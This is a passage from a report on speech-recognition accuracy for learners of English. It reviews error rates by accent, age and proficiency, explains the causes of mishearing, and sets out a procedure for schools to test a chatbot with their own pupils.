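An average over all learners hides large differences between first languages. Roll and Graham grouped speakers by how their first language uses pitch. In a tonal language, such as Mandarin or Vietnamese, pitch can distinguish one word from another. Canary-1B got about 10% of the words wrong for speakers of tonal languages, and about 5.5% for speakers of languages that, like English, stress certain syllables. The first figure is about 1.8 times the second, though the paper describes it as more than double. The exact ratio is uncertain because the tonal group had 21 speakers and the native English group only five. A higher error rate for speakers of tonal languages is plausible, since other researchers also find high error rates for Vietnamese speakers.

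In *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, McGuire (2025) tested five widely available recognisers on read sentences and free speech from adults with six different first languages. Many of the sentences contained names like "Whittemore" or phrases such as "by golly", so McGuire kept only those made up of the 2,800 most common English words. The match error rate was 0.7% for American speakers and 14.3% for Vietnamese speakers. This measure includes the extra words a recogniser adds in the total it divides by, so it can't exceed 100% and is equal to or slightly lower than word error rate.

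*Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents* (2026), an article in *TESOL Quarterly*, suggests that learners with high error rates in speech recognition are not necessarily hard to understand. The researchers counted the errors that Siri and Google Assistant made in transcribing three sets of learner recordings. The first had 12 speakers of Chinese, Indian, Spanish and South African English, and the second had 60 samples of people with the same backgrounds reading aloud. The third had 40 answers from the TOEFL, an English exam for university applicants, by speakers of Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Spanish.

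The assistants' accuracy varied with the speaker's first language. Five human experts then transcribed the TOEFL answers, and their accuracy showed no such bias. In Munro and Derwing's terms, test-takers with different first languages were about equally intelligible to trained listeners but not equally intelligible to the software.

That result supports the judgement of a teacher who understands a pupil when the chatbot doesn't. But it rests on 40 answers in four language groups, perhaps ten each, which is too few to rule out a modest human bias. The transcribers were experts, and someone who rarely talks to learners may do worse. Most chatbots don't use Siri or Google Assistant to recognise speech, so the article is better evidence that recogniser bias exists than of its size in a given app.

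On Common Voice, one of the collections Roll and Graham used, most of the models they tried made nearly as many errors on native speakers as on learners. Volunteers for Common Voice record themselves reading sentences and describe their own accent. Roll and Graham suggest that the varied recordings in a crowdsourced collection may hide the usual difference. For example, a native speaker with a poor microphone can easily get a worse transcript than a learner with a good one.

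Near-equal averages can also hide big differences between accents. Ginjala and colleagues split Common Voice into six accent groups, and Whisper-large-v3 got 3.6% of the words wrong for Canadian accents, 7.5% for American ones and 19.0% for Indian ones. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's error rates for the same accents were much closer together, at 4.6%, 5.8% and 7.8%. The gap widened when the researchers added background noise, as its rate for Indian accents rose to 11.3% while the Canadian rate fell slightly to 3.9%.

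A learner's first language is still a rough guide at best to how often they will be misheard. Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, compared the distance of each speaker's first language from English with the errors of two Whisper models, Parakeet and Canary. Errors generally rose with distance, but distance accounted for between 1% and 56% of the variation, depending on the model and the recordings. In one American collection errors fell with distance, probably because of who was sampled. A school can expect more recognition errors for Vietnamese speakers than for Dutch speakers, but it can't look up a reliable error rate for either.

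### Progress since 2021

Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether these gaps are closing as recognisers improve. In *Connecting the Dots*, they ran 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard accent, either mainstream American or southern British English, with the accent that the recognisers handled worst on average.

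Over the whole period, the average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish English against southern British, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers against Americans reading from *The Little Prince*. These figures are for the accent with the largest gap in each set, so most learners would see a smaller one.

The gap shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight sets. One was the British and Irish set, where it widened again with each of the most recent releases. The other has speakers of six first languages reading sentences, and recognisers did worst on the Vietnamese speakers. Even the best recogniser for their speech, one of Alibaba's Qwen models, had a gap of 10 points.

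Some newer models were also much worse than older ones. On short sentences read by speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, Meta's MMS from 2023 had an error rate 65 percentage points higher than that of the Whisper version released before it. This comparison is a little unfair, because MMS was built to cover more than a thousand languages and wasn't offered as an upgrade to Whisper. NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen, released in July 2025, is a fairer example. It topped a public leaderboard with an error rate of about 5%, but on Cantonese-accented English its error rate was 6.7 points higher than that of the original Whisper from 2022.

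Metzger and colleagues found that when one recogniser replaced another, performance worsened less for American speakers than for the worst-served accents in every test set that included American speakers. This matters for schools because an app's maker can switch to a recogniser that scores better overall but worse for some pupils. A supplier that checks only native speech might never notice that those pupils are being misheard more often.

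### The speech models behind current chatbots

Most of the tests above involve Whisper and other recognisers that anyone can download. Commercial chatbots often use newer models that only the supplier can run. In 2026, several groups tested such models on accented English.

In July, *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) compared speech recognisers on native and non-native speakers of English. Among the top ten systems, error rates ranged from 4.38% to 6.96% for native speakers and from 6.58% to 12.96% for non-native speakers. The gap between the two groups was smallest for ElevenLabs' Scribe, at 2.15 percentage points, and largest for AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro, at 8.04. Ayllon and colleagues work for Hume AI, which sells voice technology, so a school might want to see the ranking confirmed elsewhere.

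AssemblyAI's Universal-3-Pro made fewer errors than Whisper in a test on actual learners. In *Beyond WER*, Husain, Pandey and Singh (2026) used conversations from Stimuler, a speaking-practice app, so their test is about as close to a chatbot lesson as any with published figures. Universal-3-Pro's error rate was 7.2% for learners in India, 9.9% in Indonesia and 13.0% in Latin America, compared with 9.6%, 12.7% and 16.4% for Whisper. However, another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the reference transcripts, and people checked only 250 per region. If Gemini and a recogniser made the same mistake, the score would not include it.

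Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaSpeechBench*, collected ten hours of spontaneous speech for each of six English accents from YouTube and had people transcribe it. The word error rates below, published in June, come from a selection of the models they tested:

| Model | Chinese | Indian | Japanese | Filipino | Singaporean | Scottish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o Transcribe | 66.1% | 17.1% | 38.6% | 38.0% | 35.9% | 43.6% |
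| Google Gemini 3.0 Flash | 20.6% | 8.3% | 30.4% | 15.8% | 16.3% | 34.4% |
| Google Chirp 3 | 16.8% | 8.1% | 18.7% | 12.0% | 16.6% | 31.3% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 18.7% | 11.8% | 25.6% | 20.1% | 18.8% | 36.4% |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 17.3% | 7.9% | 17.6% | 13.7% | 14.0% | 27.2% |
| Alibaba Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 13.0% | 7.2% | 15.7% | 11.7% | 12.5% | 24.3% |

These rates are higher than most of the others, probably because YouTube videos contain background noise and people talking over each other. The speakers also aren't necessarily learners. Many Singaporeans grow up with English, and the Scottish speakers are mostly native speakers, yet they had the highest error rate with every model tested except GPT-4o Transcribe. An unusual accent can cause as many recognition errors as limited English.

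The table also shows that a single error rate is an unreliable guide to a model's accuracy. Whisper Large v3 got 7.9% of the words wrong for Indian English here and 19.0% in the Common Voice test that Ginjala and colleagues published two months earlier. The two tests used different recordings and scoring, so a supplier could honestly quote either number. GPT-4o Transcribe's 66.1% on Chinese-accented English is so much higher than the other rates that accent alone is unlikely to explain it. The model may have dropped long stretches of speech or replied in the wrong language. A school using it with Chinese speakers would want to find out the cause.

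None of these tests covers GPT-Live, the model behind ChatGPT Voice. Mansoor and colleagues tested it in November and found an error rate of 7.3% on English recorded in quiet conditions, but they give no separate figures for learners. On whispered English, GPT-Live's error rate rose only to 8.8%, while Zoom's rose from 7.4% to 34.7%, almost entirely because of missing words. Whispering may resemble the way shy pupils mumble, so two products that do equally well on ordinary speech could perform very differently with these pupils.

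A search turned up no published error rate for GPT-Live on learners' English, and any such figure would describe only its transcripts.

### Beginners

Recognisers make more errors on learners who know less English. *Proficiency-Aware Adaptation and Data Augmentation for Robust L2 ASR* (2025) gives error rates by CEFR level for five systems. All five did worst on A2 speakers and improved steadily up to C1. Whisper-small got nearly 17% of the words wrong at A2 and under 8% at C1. The number of training examples at each level doesn't seem to explain the gap, since C1 speech was also fairly rare in the data and still had the fewest errors. Hesitations, pauses and fillers, which are common at the lower levels, contributed to the errors as much as pronunciation did.

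An error rate of 17% is also harder on a beginner than on an advanced learner. A C1 learner's thirty-word answer with two or three errors still gives the language model plenty of context, but one error in an answer of two or three words, like many of those in Delhi, can leave it with no usable context.

A2 was the lowest level in those results, and the Speak & Improve recordings also start at A2. No recent figures appear to exist for any recogniser with A1 and pre-A1 learners, who most need patient speaking practice. Recognisers presumably make more errors with these learners than with those at A2, although beginners may also use simpler words and familiar phrases that recognisers handle well.

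### Children

Most research on recognisers and children involves children speaking their first language. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) reviews several such tests, mostly of very young children. In one, a system using Whisper got 18% of the words wrong for children aged three to five and 12% for adults. Another, using head-worn cameras in American homes, found error rates of 21% to 111% for children, highest for the youngest, and 30% to 37% for adults. In a third, the error rates for adults and children were both about 15%. Younger speakers can clearly be harder to recognise, but the recordings differ too much to say by how much.

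The evidence on teenagers is also unclear. In the Common Voice test by Ginjala and colleagues, Whisper-large-v3 got 12.3% of teenagers' words wrong and 7.4% of those spoken by people in their forties. But it got 13.4% wrong for people in their twenties, so teenagers' voices themselves are probably not the cause. Younger volunteers may be more likely to have accents that the recogniser handles badly.

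Researchers have published even less on children learning a new language. In *Transcribing Children's Speech*, Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine recognisers on Dutch-speaking children. Tu and colleagues include ten hours of YouTube recordings of English-speaking children but don't distinguish learners from native speakers. A project to train a recogniser on the speech of Swiss pupils learning English produced error rates, but not for the models in current chatbots.

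*Beyond Aggregate WER* (2026), a paper on online Spanish lessons, notes that earlier studies of classroom speech did not compare recognition error rates for teachers and learners in the same lessons. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of a learner's error rate comes from being a learner and how much from the room and the microphone.

There seem to be no published error rates from 2026 for any of the speech models in current chatbots when the speakers are children learning English at primary or lower secondary level. There also seem to be none for learners who mix English with their first language in a sentence, as the pupils in Delhi did. Coverage of first languages is uneven too. Cheng and colleagues say that the learners in the available recordings come mainly from Europe and East Asia, and they left multilingual speakers out of their analysis. Camille's first language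 is well represented, but she is a child near the bottom of the CEFR scale, and the closest published figures come from adults who know more English.

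## Why recognisers mishear learners

A recogniser works from the sounds in the audio and from statistics about which words usually go together. A learner's speech can be unusual in both ways. If a learner drops the *h* in "hungry", the sounds point towards "angry". If the learner asks "What do you favourite food?", the usual word patterns point towards "What's your favourite food?" The recogniser can also make errors that don't come from the learner's speech, such as writing words during a silence. One wrong word could have several causes, but a handful of sentences usually shows a pattern.

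### Swapped, added and dropped sounds

Learners often replace an English sound that their first language lacks with the nearest one it has. If the result is close to another English word, the recogniser may write that word instead. *LearnerVoice* (Kim, Myung and colleagues, 2024), a study of Korean adults' online lessons, gives the example of "I am worker" transcribed as "I am walker". Learners also add sounds. Many Spanish speakers, like some of the pupils in Delhi, put a short vowel before "school", so "I like school" might be transcribed as "I like a school" or "I like his school".

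Recognisers also mishear native speakers who drop sounds. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM on Americans from the Pacific Northwest in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*. The recognisers' errors included "neck" for "next" and "tess" for "test". Vietnamese learners often leave off final consonants, so they are likely to get many transcripts with errors like these.

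Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, show that an accent can cause many errors even when the speaker's English is fluent. They ran a version of Whisper on five minutes of conversation from each of 13 young men in Bradford and Leicester, nine of them from Punjabi-speaking backgrounds. All were born in Britain and spoke into good microphones in a quiet room. Errors still made up about 10% of the transcripts. The most common error was a wrong word, which usually sounded like the right one, and most of the wrong words changed the meaning.

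The sign of a pronunciation problem is that the recogniser keeps making the same swap in ordinary words. It will probably transcribe Camille's "hungry" as "angry" again next week, and it may do the same with other French speakers. A German classmate shouldn't have this problem, because German has an *h*.

### Stress and rhythm

English speakers stress some syllables and hurry over others, which helps listeners tell where words begin and end. Learners often keep the rhythm of their first language. French speakers tend to stress the end of a word or phrase, so a French learner may say "desert" as "de-SERT", and a recogniser could transcribe "The desert is hot" as "The dessert is hot."

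Rhythm can also shift the boundaries between words. Harrington and colleagues found "summer's" transcribed as "some of us", and "music or radio" as "music already". They don't attribute these errors to rhythm, but a rhythm error would look similar, with roughly the right sounds and word breaks in the wrong places. If Camille copies her teacher's rhythm and the transcript improves, rhythm was probably the cause.

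Researchers know less about rhythm than about individual sounds. In *Towards inclusive automatic speech recognition*, Feng, Halpern and colleagues (2023) examined which speech sounds two types of recogniser got wrong in Dutch and Mandarin. The hardest sounds were mostly the same for speakers the recognisers handled well and those they handled badly. Learners of Dutch were a partial exception, as their hardest sounds included vowels known to be difficult to learn. The researchers concluded that pronunciation explained only a fraction of the gaps in accuracy between speakers. They suggested that pitch, speaking rate, intonation and choice of words might account for some of the rest, but didn't test these.

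Scott and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion, that differences in pronunciation are the main source of bias in commercial recognisers, but their evidence is limited. They tested four recognisers on 16 people saying single words in a fixed sentence ("write ___ today"), which gives a recogniser almost no context. The three pronunciation features they counted coincided with only 13 of the 1,854 errors that Apple's recogniser made on African American speakers. The recognisers also date from 2022. Pronunciation clearly matters, but teachers shouldn't assume it explains every error.

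### Children's voices

Children have shorter vocal tracts than adults, which raises the frequencies that distinguish one vowel from another. A recogniser trained mainly on adult speech may therefore mistake one of a child's vowels for another and transcribe "My pen is red" as "My pan is red." Children's speech also varies more than adults' speech. The same child may say a word differently a minute later, and a seven-year-old sounds quite unlike a twelve-year-old.

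Feng, Halpern and colleagues found that Dutch recognisers made more errors with native-speaking children aged 7 to 11 than with teenagers. The children's error rates were about 12 percentage points higher when both groups read aloud, and about 7 points higher when they talked to a machine. But among people learning Dutch, the recognisers did about as well with children as with adults. So a young voice doesn't always make a learner harder to recognise, although the comparison of learners involved only 53 children and 45 adults.

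The Swiss project that trained a recogniser on pupils' English gives an idea of how age and limited English together affect recognition. In *Error-preserving Automatic Speech Recognition of Young English Learners' Language*, Michot, Hürlimann and colleagues (2024) recorded 327 pupils aged 9 to 14, most of them probably at A1 or A2, doing role plays, guessing games and interviews. Three older Whisper models got between 25% and 30% of the words wrong. Some of these errors come from the children's grammar and use of German words, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of their voices alone.

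If a child's voice is causing the recognition errors, they tend to change each time the child repeats the sentence, and an older pupil with the same first language and a similar level of English will usually get a better transcript.

### Classroom noise

Steady noise covers quiet consonants such as *f* and *s*. Other pupils' voices can do more harm, because the recogniser may transcribe them too. *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (2025) reports that when people near a young child talked over each other, Whisper was more likely to make errors the closer their voices were in loudness.

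The clearest sign that noise is causing errors is a transcript containing words that somebody else said. If a learner says "I have two cats" while a classmate says "It's my turn," the transcript might read "I have my turn." Another sign is that the whole class gets worse transcripts at the same time, whatever their first languages. Repeating a few of the same sentences somewhere quieter, such as the corridor, will usually show whether noise is the cause.

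### Pauses, restarts and learner grammar

Learners hesitate, repeat themselves and start again more than native speakers do, and recognisers often leave these out of the transcript. Kim and colleagues had people label the cause of each error that an English-only version of Whisper made in 16 lessons. Of 4,139 errors, 37.6% involved fillers such as "um", 17.1% involved repeats or self-corrections, and 4.8% involved ungrammatical expressions. In *Adapting an ASR Foundation Model for Spoken Language Assessment* (2023), an unmodified Whisper model transcribed only 5 of the 2,661 hesitations in a set of learners' answers.

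Most of these omissions don't matter in a conversation. If a learner says "it can it can increase" and the transcript reads "it can increase", the meaning is the same. But a correction can disappear along with the hesitation, so "I have two, no, three brothers" might become "I have two brothers." A long pause can also split a sentence in two, which leaves the recogniser with less context for each half. If a learner says "I want to", pauses, and then says "see", the second part could come out as "Sea."

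Recognisers also correct grammar. A Swiss pupil asked "What do you favourite food?" and Whisper's large model wrote "what's your favorite food". When pupils said "have" where they needed a different word, such as "has", the model kept "have" 59% of the time and changed it to "has" 23% of the time. Overall, it changed or dropped 47% of the words that transcribers had marked as mistakes.

A recogniser that corrects a learner's grammar may well help the conversation, since the chatbot receives a clear question. But if the chatbot is also supposed to correct the learner, its language model can't point out a mistake that isn't in the transcript. A teacher can check for this by saying "She have a dog" and seeing whether the transcript keeps the mistake.

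### Names, foods and first-language words

Recognisers tend to replace words that were rare in their training data with more common ones that sound similar. One of Kim and colleagues' learners mentioned the American executive Sheryl Sandberg, and the recogniser transcribed the name as "sheraton burr". An Indian pupil who says "I ate idli for breakfast", meaning a steamed rice cake, might see "I ate Italy for breakfast".

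Words from the learner's first language cause similar errors. If a pupil says "I played with my bhai", using the Hindi word for brother, the recogniser may substitute an English word and write "I played with my bye." Sometimes the result is harmless, as when a Swiss pupil said "It have a Lampe" and Whisper wrote "it has a lamp", a fair translation of the German. But Michot and colleagues found that even Whisper's large model, which can transcribe German, didn't detect switches between the languages well.

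In these cases the recogniser usually gets the rest of the sentence right. The best check is to have a fluent English speaker say the same name or word. If the recogniser fails again, the learner's accent is not the main problem.

### Too little learner speech in training

Michot and colleagues report that many recognisers are trained mainly on recordings of adult native speakers reading aloud. *Acoustically Precise Hesitation Tagging Is Essential for End-to-End Verbatim Transcription Systems* (2025) adds that few large public collections of learners' speech come with detailed transcripts. This shortage helps explain several of the causes above. A recogniser trained on thousands of French children saying "'ungry" would be less likely to write "angry".

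The amount of training speech doesn't fully explain recognisers' biases, though. The Dutch recognisers that Feng, Halpern and colleagues tested were trained on 230 hours of men's speech and 193 hours of women's, yet overall they recognised women as well as men or better. The two types of recogniser in the study were trained on the same recordings but had different biases, so the design of the model also plays a part.

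Comparing two recognisers helps to reveal a problem with a recogniser's training. Suppose Camille's teacher understands her easily, but the school's chatbot gets most of her sentences wrong. If a different recogniser transcribes the same recording correctly, Camille spoke clearly enough, and the first recogniser is badly suited to her speech.

### A preference for likely words

Speech recognisers' preference for common word sequences usually helps. *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors* (2025) tested WhisperX, a transcription tool built on Whisper, on slips of the tongue. When people got a sound wrong, WhisperX wrote the word they meant in 81% of cases, the slip itself in 2% and something else in 17%. When people used the wrong word altogether, it wrote the intended word in 43% of cases, the wrong one in 31% and something else in 26%. Learners probably benefit from this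 preference too, since without it their unusual vowels would cause more errors.

The recogniser's preference for common wording causes errors when a learner says something true but unusual. "We have a goat in the flat" might become "We have a coat in the flat." In the worst cases, the recogniser writes something fluent that barely resembles the sound. *Phoneme-Guided Initialization for LLM-based Speech Recognition* (2026) distinguishes such errors from "sound-faithful" ones in tests on Mandarin and Japanese. Fluent errors can be hard to spot because the transcript reads well, and a teacher without the recording may assume the learner said those words. To check, the learner can use the same word in an ordinary sentence, such as "The goat is on the farm." If the recogniser now gets "goat" right, the surrounding words probably caused the earlier error.

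One might expect recognisers with a strong language model to be worst for speakers with accents, because those models learn mostly from standard written English. Ginjala and colleagues designed their 2026 study to test this. They compared nine recognisers of three kinds on about 43,000 recordings:

| Kind of recogniser | Models tested | Highest accent error rate divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| No language model | Wav2Vec2 | 2.1 |
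| Learned word patterns from transcripts of speech | Three sizes of Whisper | 3.2 to 5.3 |
| Attached to a language model that learned from text | Five models, including two from Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR family | 1.8 to 3.7 |

The ratios come from the Common Voice recordings. Adding a large language model didn't consistently widen the gap between accents. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the smallest gap, and Whisper-large-v3 had the largest. Wav2Vec2's fairly small gap is again misleading, because the model got 23% of all words wrong.

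The researchers suggest that how a recogniser compresses audio before turning it into words matters more. Among the recognisers attached to a language model, those that compressed the audio least tended to treat accents most equally. That is plausible, because heavy compression could lose the small differences in sound needed to recognise words in an unfamiliar accent. But the recognisers also had different training data, so the study can't separate its effect from that of compression.

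### Text that nobody said

Some recognisers write words even when the audio is silent or unclear. Harrington and colleagues couldn't make out 69 passages even after several rounds of listening. The recogniser wrote something for 57 of them (83%) and skipped the other 12 without marking a gap. A teacher couldn't tell from the transcript which words were guesses.

Ginjala and colleagues found that Whisper-large-v3 invented text when transcribing Indian-accented English, adding 9.6 words for every 100 spoken. The smaller Whisper-medium added 1.5 words per 100 on the same recordings, and Whisper-large-v3 added 1.0 on American accents. None of the recognisers attached to a language model added more than 3.1 on the Indian recordings.

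Whisper-large-v3 added 495 words in all. About 43% came from loops, in which it kept repeating a phrase. One sentence about an officer named Boyd became "the 1st day of the 1st day of" and so on. About 48% were mostly small grammatical words, and the remaining 9% changed the meaning, as when "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens".

The loops make the error rate for Indian accents unstable. The published figure is 19.0%, but the researchers estimated a range of 9.5% to 43.5% because a few recordings with loops can add many errors. Most Indian-accented speakers would probably get a transcript with far fewer errors than average, while a few would get nonsense.

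Silence can also cause recognisers to invent text, a problem for learners who pause a lot. When the researchers inserted a silence a quarter as long as the recording, Whisper-small's error rate roughly quadrupled for African accents but barely changed for Canadian accents. The African group had only 51 recordings, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Invented text is easy to spot if it repeats itself, runs much longer than the speech or appears when nobody spoke. Leaving the microphone open for ten seconds without talking is a quick test. Some apps filter out silence, so it is worth repeating the test with ordinary classroom noise.

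### English taken for another language

Whisper normally identifies the language of a recording before it transcribes it, and then writes in that language. If it mistakes English for Malay, it writes Malay, however clearly the learner spoke. Feng, Tan and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition*, measured how often Whisper-small got the language right. Each row below covers 1,000 clips of English:

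| Accent | Clips identified as English |
|---|---|
| Malaysian | 61.4% |
| Filipino | 74.5% |
| Singaporean | 75.2% |
| Indian and other South Asian | 96.7% |
| United States | 98.5% |
| Hong Kong | 98.8% |
| "Non-native speaker" | 99.0% |

Whisper-small mistook nearly four in ten Malaysian clips for another language. A foreign accent alone doesn't seem to be the reason, since clips labelled "non-native speaker" did as well as American ones. The researchers point to the influence of neighbouring languages, because Singaporean English was often mistaken for Malay or Indonesian.

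In a small trial, five people in Singapore played hotel guests, and Whisper-small transcribed 59 of their 595 English requests (10%) in the wrong language. It turned one request into a string of Malay or Indonesian words that made no sense.

Whispering can make this worse. In *State-Space Models in Efficient Whispered and Multi-dialect Speech Recognition*, Farhadipour, Beigi and colleagues (2025) found that the larger Whisper-large-v2 mistook whispered Singaporean English for Malay more than 90% of the time. When they bypassed language detection, the model still got 21.7% of the whispered words wrong, compared with 7.7% of words spoken in a normal voice. A shy pupil who whispers could therefore face both problems.

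Kim and colleagues chose an English-only version of Whisper for Korean learners because multilingual versions often mistook Korean-accented English for Korean or Japanese. The mistake is easy to spot if the app shows the transcript, since words appear in another language or even another alphabet. If the transcript is hidden, the only sign may be a reply that is irrelevant or in the wrong language. Many services let the developer set the language to English, which prevents the mistake but can make words from the learner's first language harder to recognise.

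### When accent is not the cause

A group of learners can have a high error rate for reasons largely unrelated to accent. Ginjala and colleagues found an example in Fair-Speech, the collection in which people in the United States read from the same set of sentences. Whisper-large-v3 got 8.2% of the words wrong for native English speakers and only 3.8% for native Mandarin speakers. With Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, native English speakers had the highest error rate of all 21 first-language groups, at 5.1%.

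The researchers explain that the native speakers in this sample, who had the higher error rate, were disproportionately Black or Native American. All nine recognisers made more errors on Black speakers than on any other ethnic group, which raised the average for native speakers. The comparison between first languages was therefore partly a comparison between ethnic groups.

Suppose the Arabic speakers in a school year group have the worst transcripts. They might also be the newest arrivals, with the least English, or they might all practise in the last lesson of the day, when the room is loudest. A teacher who compares only the average for each first language would blame the accent. To check whether accent is the cause, the teacher could have pupils with different first languages but a similar level of English say the same sentences on the same tablet in the same room.

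Recording conditions can change which accent has the highest error rate. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted long silences into the Common Voice recordings, Whisper-large-v3's error rate for Indian accents fell from 19.2% to 14.5%, apparently because the silence interrupted whatever had been triggering the loops. But the rate for speakers from England rose from 7.7% to 30.4%. A ranking of accents from one set of recordings may therefore not apply to a class that pauses more or sits in a noisier room.

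### Matching the symptom to the cause

More than one row of this table may apply to the same learner, and the checks work best with several sentences.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary word becomes a similar-sounding one, in the same way each time | Swapped, added or dropped sound | Have a classmate with a different first language say the sentence |
| The sounds are roughly right, but the words break in the wrong places | Stress or rhythm | Have the learner copy a teacher's rhythm |
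| A young child gets different errors each time on the same sentence | Child's voice | Have an older pupil with the same first language say it |
| The transcript includes a neighbour's words, or the whole class gets worse at once | Classroom noise | Repeat the sentences in a quiet room |
| "Um", repeats and false starts are missing | Recogniser leaves out hesitations | Listen to the recording and see whether the meaning changed |
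| The transcript is more grammatical than the learner | Recogniser corrects grammar | Say "She have a dog" and read the result |
| Only names, foods or first-language words are wrong | Rare word or switch of language | Have a fluent English speaker say the same word |
| The teacher understands the learner easily, but most sentences come out wrong | Too little similar speech in training | Try the same recording with another recogniser |
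| The sentence reads well, but an unusual detail has changed | Preference for likely words | Use the same word in an ordinary sentence |
| A phrase repeats, or text appears when nobody spoke | Invented text | Leave the microphone open without speaking |
| The transcript is in another language or alphabet | English taken for another language | Set the language to English, if the app allows it, and try again |
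| One first-language group does worse than the rest | Accent, or a difference in level, room or equipment | Compare pupils of similar level on the same sentences, tablet and room |

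## Testing a chatbot with your own learners

A school can't judge from published error rates how well a chatbot will understand its own pupils. Hardly any of these rates cover children or beginners, and a supplier can change the recogniser at any time. A school can run its own test with about twenty learners, the tablets they normally use and two people willing to transcribe. Developers can follow the same procedure with more learners.

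### Choosing the learners

To find out whether a chatbot mishears Vietnamese speakers more often than French speakers, a school needs two groups that are similar in age and level and differ only in first language. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, recommend describing speakers by as many traits as possible, because a gap between two broad groups can come from a trait nobody recorded. But the more narrowly a school defines a group, the fewer pupils fit it, and results from a group of three mostly reflect those three children. It is easier to test one comparison at a time, for instance between first languages among 11- and 12-year-olds at A1.

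Asking for volunteers risks testing only the keenest speakers. Drawing names at random from the pupils who have permission to take part avoids this, but some pupils may still drop out. Nanhekhan (2025), in *Sensitivity of Automatic Speech Recognition on Non-Native Speakers Accents*, collected recordings through an online survey, and many people gave up when they reached the recording step. In a school, the pupils who drop out then may be the quiet ones whom the recogniser mishears most.

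Some first languages will have only one or two speakers. Herron and colleagues suggest that researchers can merge such speakers into an "other" group, although this hides the differences between them. A teacher can instead look at those pupils' results one by one.

### Permission to record

Children's voices are personal data, so a school should consult whoever handles its data protection before recording anyone. Parents need to know who will hear the recordings, which companies will receive them, how long the school will keep them and how to have them deleted. Testing an online chatbot sends the audio to outside servers, and Mansoor and colleagues note that the providers in their study processed the recordings under the providers' own terms of service. The child should agree too, and a pupil who says no should have an equally good activity instead.

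A test of this kind needs only each learner's first language, level and age. EU law protects some other information more strictly, including ethnic origin and health. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lets more organisations process such data to look for bias, including those that merely use high-risk AI systems, but only exceptionally, where strictly necessary and under safeguards. Most schools can avoid the issue by not collecting such data.

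### Recording in the real room

Each pupil does three things on the usual tablet, in the usual room, with classmates around:

- **Read speech:** the pupil reads ten short sentences aloud, the same ten for everyone, including a few names and foods.
- **Free speech:** the pupil talks with the chatbot for about five minutes on set topics, such as family or games.
- **Silence:** the pupil leaves the microphone open for ten seconds without speaking.

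Pupils are easier to compare when they read sentences aloud, since everyone says roughly the same words, but unscripted speech is a better guide to how the chatbot will perform in a lesson.

A chatbot would probably make fewer recognition errors in a quiet office than in a classroom. Mansoor and colleagues tested eleven recognisers on sentences picked up by a distant microphone while several people talked in the background, and error rates ranged from 38.7% to 94.9%. A tablet on the pupil's desk should do better than a microphone across the room, but background talk is normal when fifteen pupils practise at once.

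The pupils should use the app itself, because uploading their recordings to a recogniser's website would skip any processing the app does to the sound first. For instance, when Mansoor and colleagues used a voice activity detector to remove apparent silence before the sound reached Whisper, the error rate on whispered English rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. The app's language setting should also match the one the class will use. With only English selected, three of the recognisers lost the other language in 86% to 99% of recordings that joined English to a second language. This would affect pupils who switch to their first language when stuck.

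If the app doesn't store audio, a phone next to the tablet can record both sides of the conversation. The testers also need the chatbot's replies, because in a single-model system the on-screen transcript of the learner's speech may not match what the model responded to.

### Writing the reference transcripts

Two people listen to each recording separately and write down exactly what the pupil said, including mistakes such as "He go to school". They need to agree on rules beforehand, such as whether to write "um" and how to mark a word they can't make out. They should not see the chatbot's transcript first, because it is hard to hear "hungry" after reading "angry".

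Then they compare their versions, listen again wherever they differ and settle on one. If they can't agree on a word, they can ask the pupil the same day or leave it out of the scoring. It helps to record how often they disagreed before settling, because if two careful people differ on 5% of the words, a 2-point difference between two chatbots means little.

The sentences learners read aloud need transcribing too, since readers don't always follow the script. A member of Mansoor and colleagues' team read 106 prepared messages aloud and departed from the text in 85 of them. Beginners will probably do so more often, and a line skipped by a child shouldn't count as a recogniser error.

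### What to count

Word error rate combines missing, wrong and extra words, and it helps to report them separately. Many missing words suggest that the app cut pupils off or discarded quiet speech. Many wrong words point to accent, unfamiliar names or noise. Extra words may come from a neighbour's speech, or the recogniser may have invented them.

Some of the most important problems barely affect the total, so the testers should count them as well:

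| Count | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Names | The share of spoken names that appear correctly in the transcript |
| Turns whose meaning changed | Turns where a sensible reply to the transcript would not suit what the pupil said |
| Turns the pupil had to repeat | Turns where the pupil said the same thing again because the chatbot had misunderstood or cut in |
| Invented text | Silent recordings for which the transcript contains any words |

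In Mansoor and colleagues' English test, Deepgram's recogniser got names right 9.7 percentage points less often than other words. This added only about 0.2 points to its overall error rate, because names made up 183 of the 10,776 words.

Whether the meaning changed is a matter of judgement, so two people should assess each turn independently. In Camille's sentence about her hungry little brother, losing "little" wouldn't count, but "angry" for "hungry" would. Confusing "Yes" with "Yeah" wouldn't count, because nobody would reply to them differently.

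You can quickly check whether a chatbot's speech recognition invents text by giving it recordings without speech. One version of Whisper produced text for all ten such recordings, mostly "you" or "Thank you for watching."

### Spelling, punctuation and numbers

The same transcript can get different scores under different comparison rules. If a pupil says "It's seven o'clock, okay?" and the transcript reads "It is 7 o'clock OK", the score depends on whether the rules count differences in contractions, numerals, spelling and punctuation as errors.

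| | | | | | |
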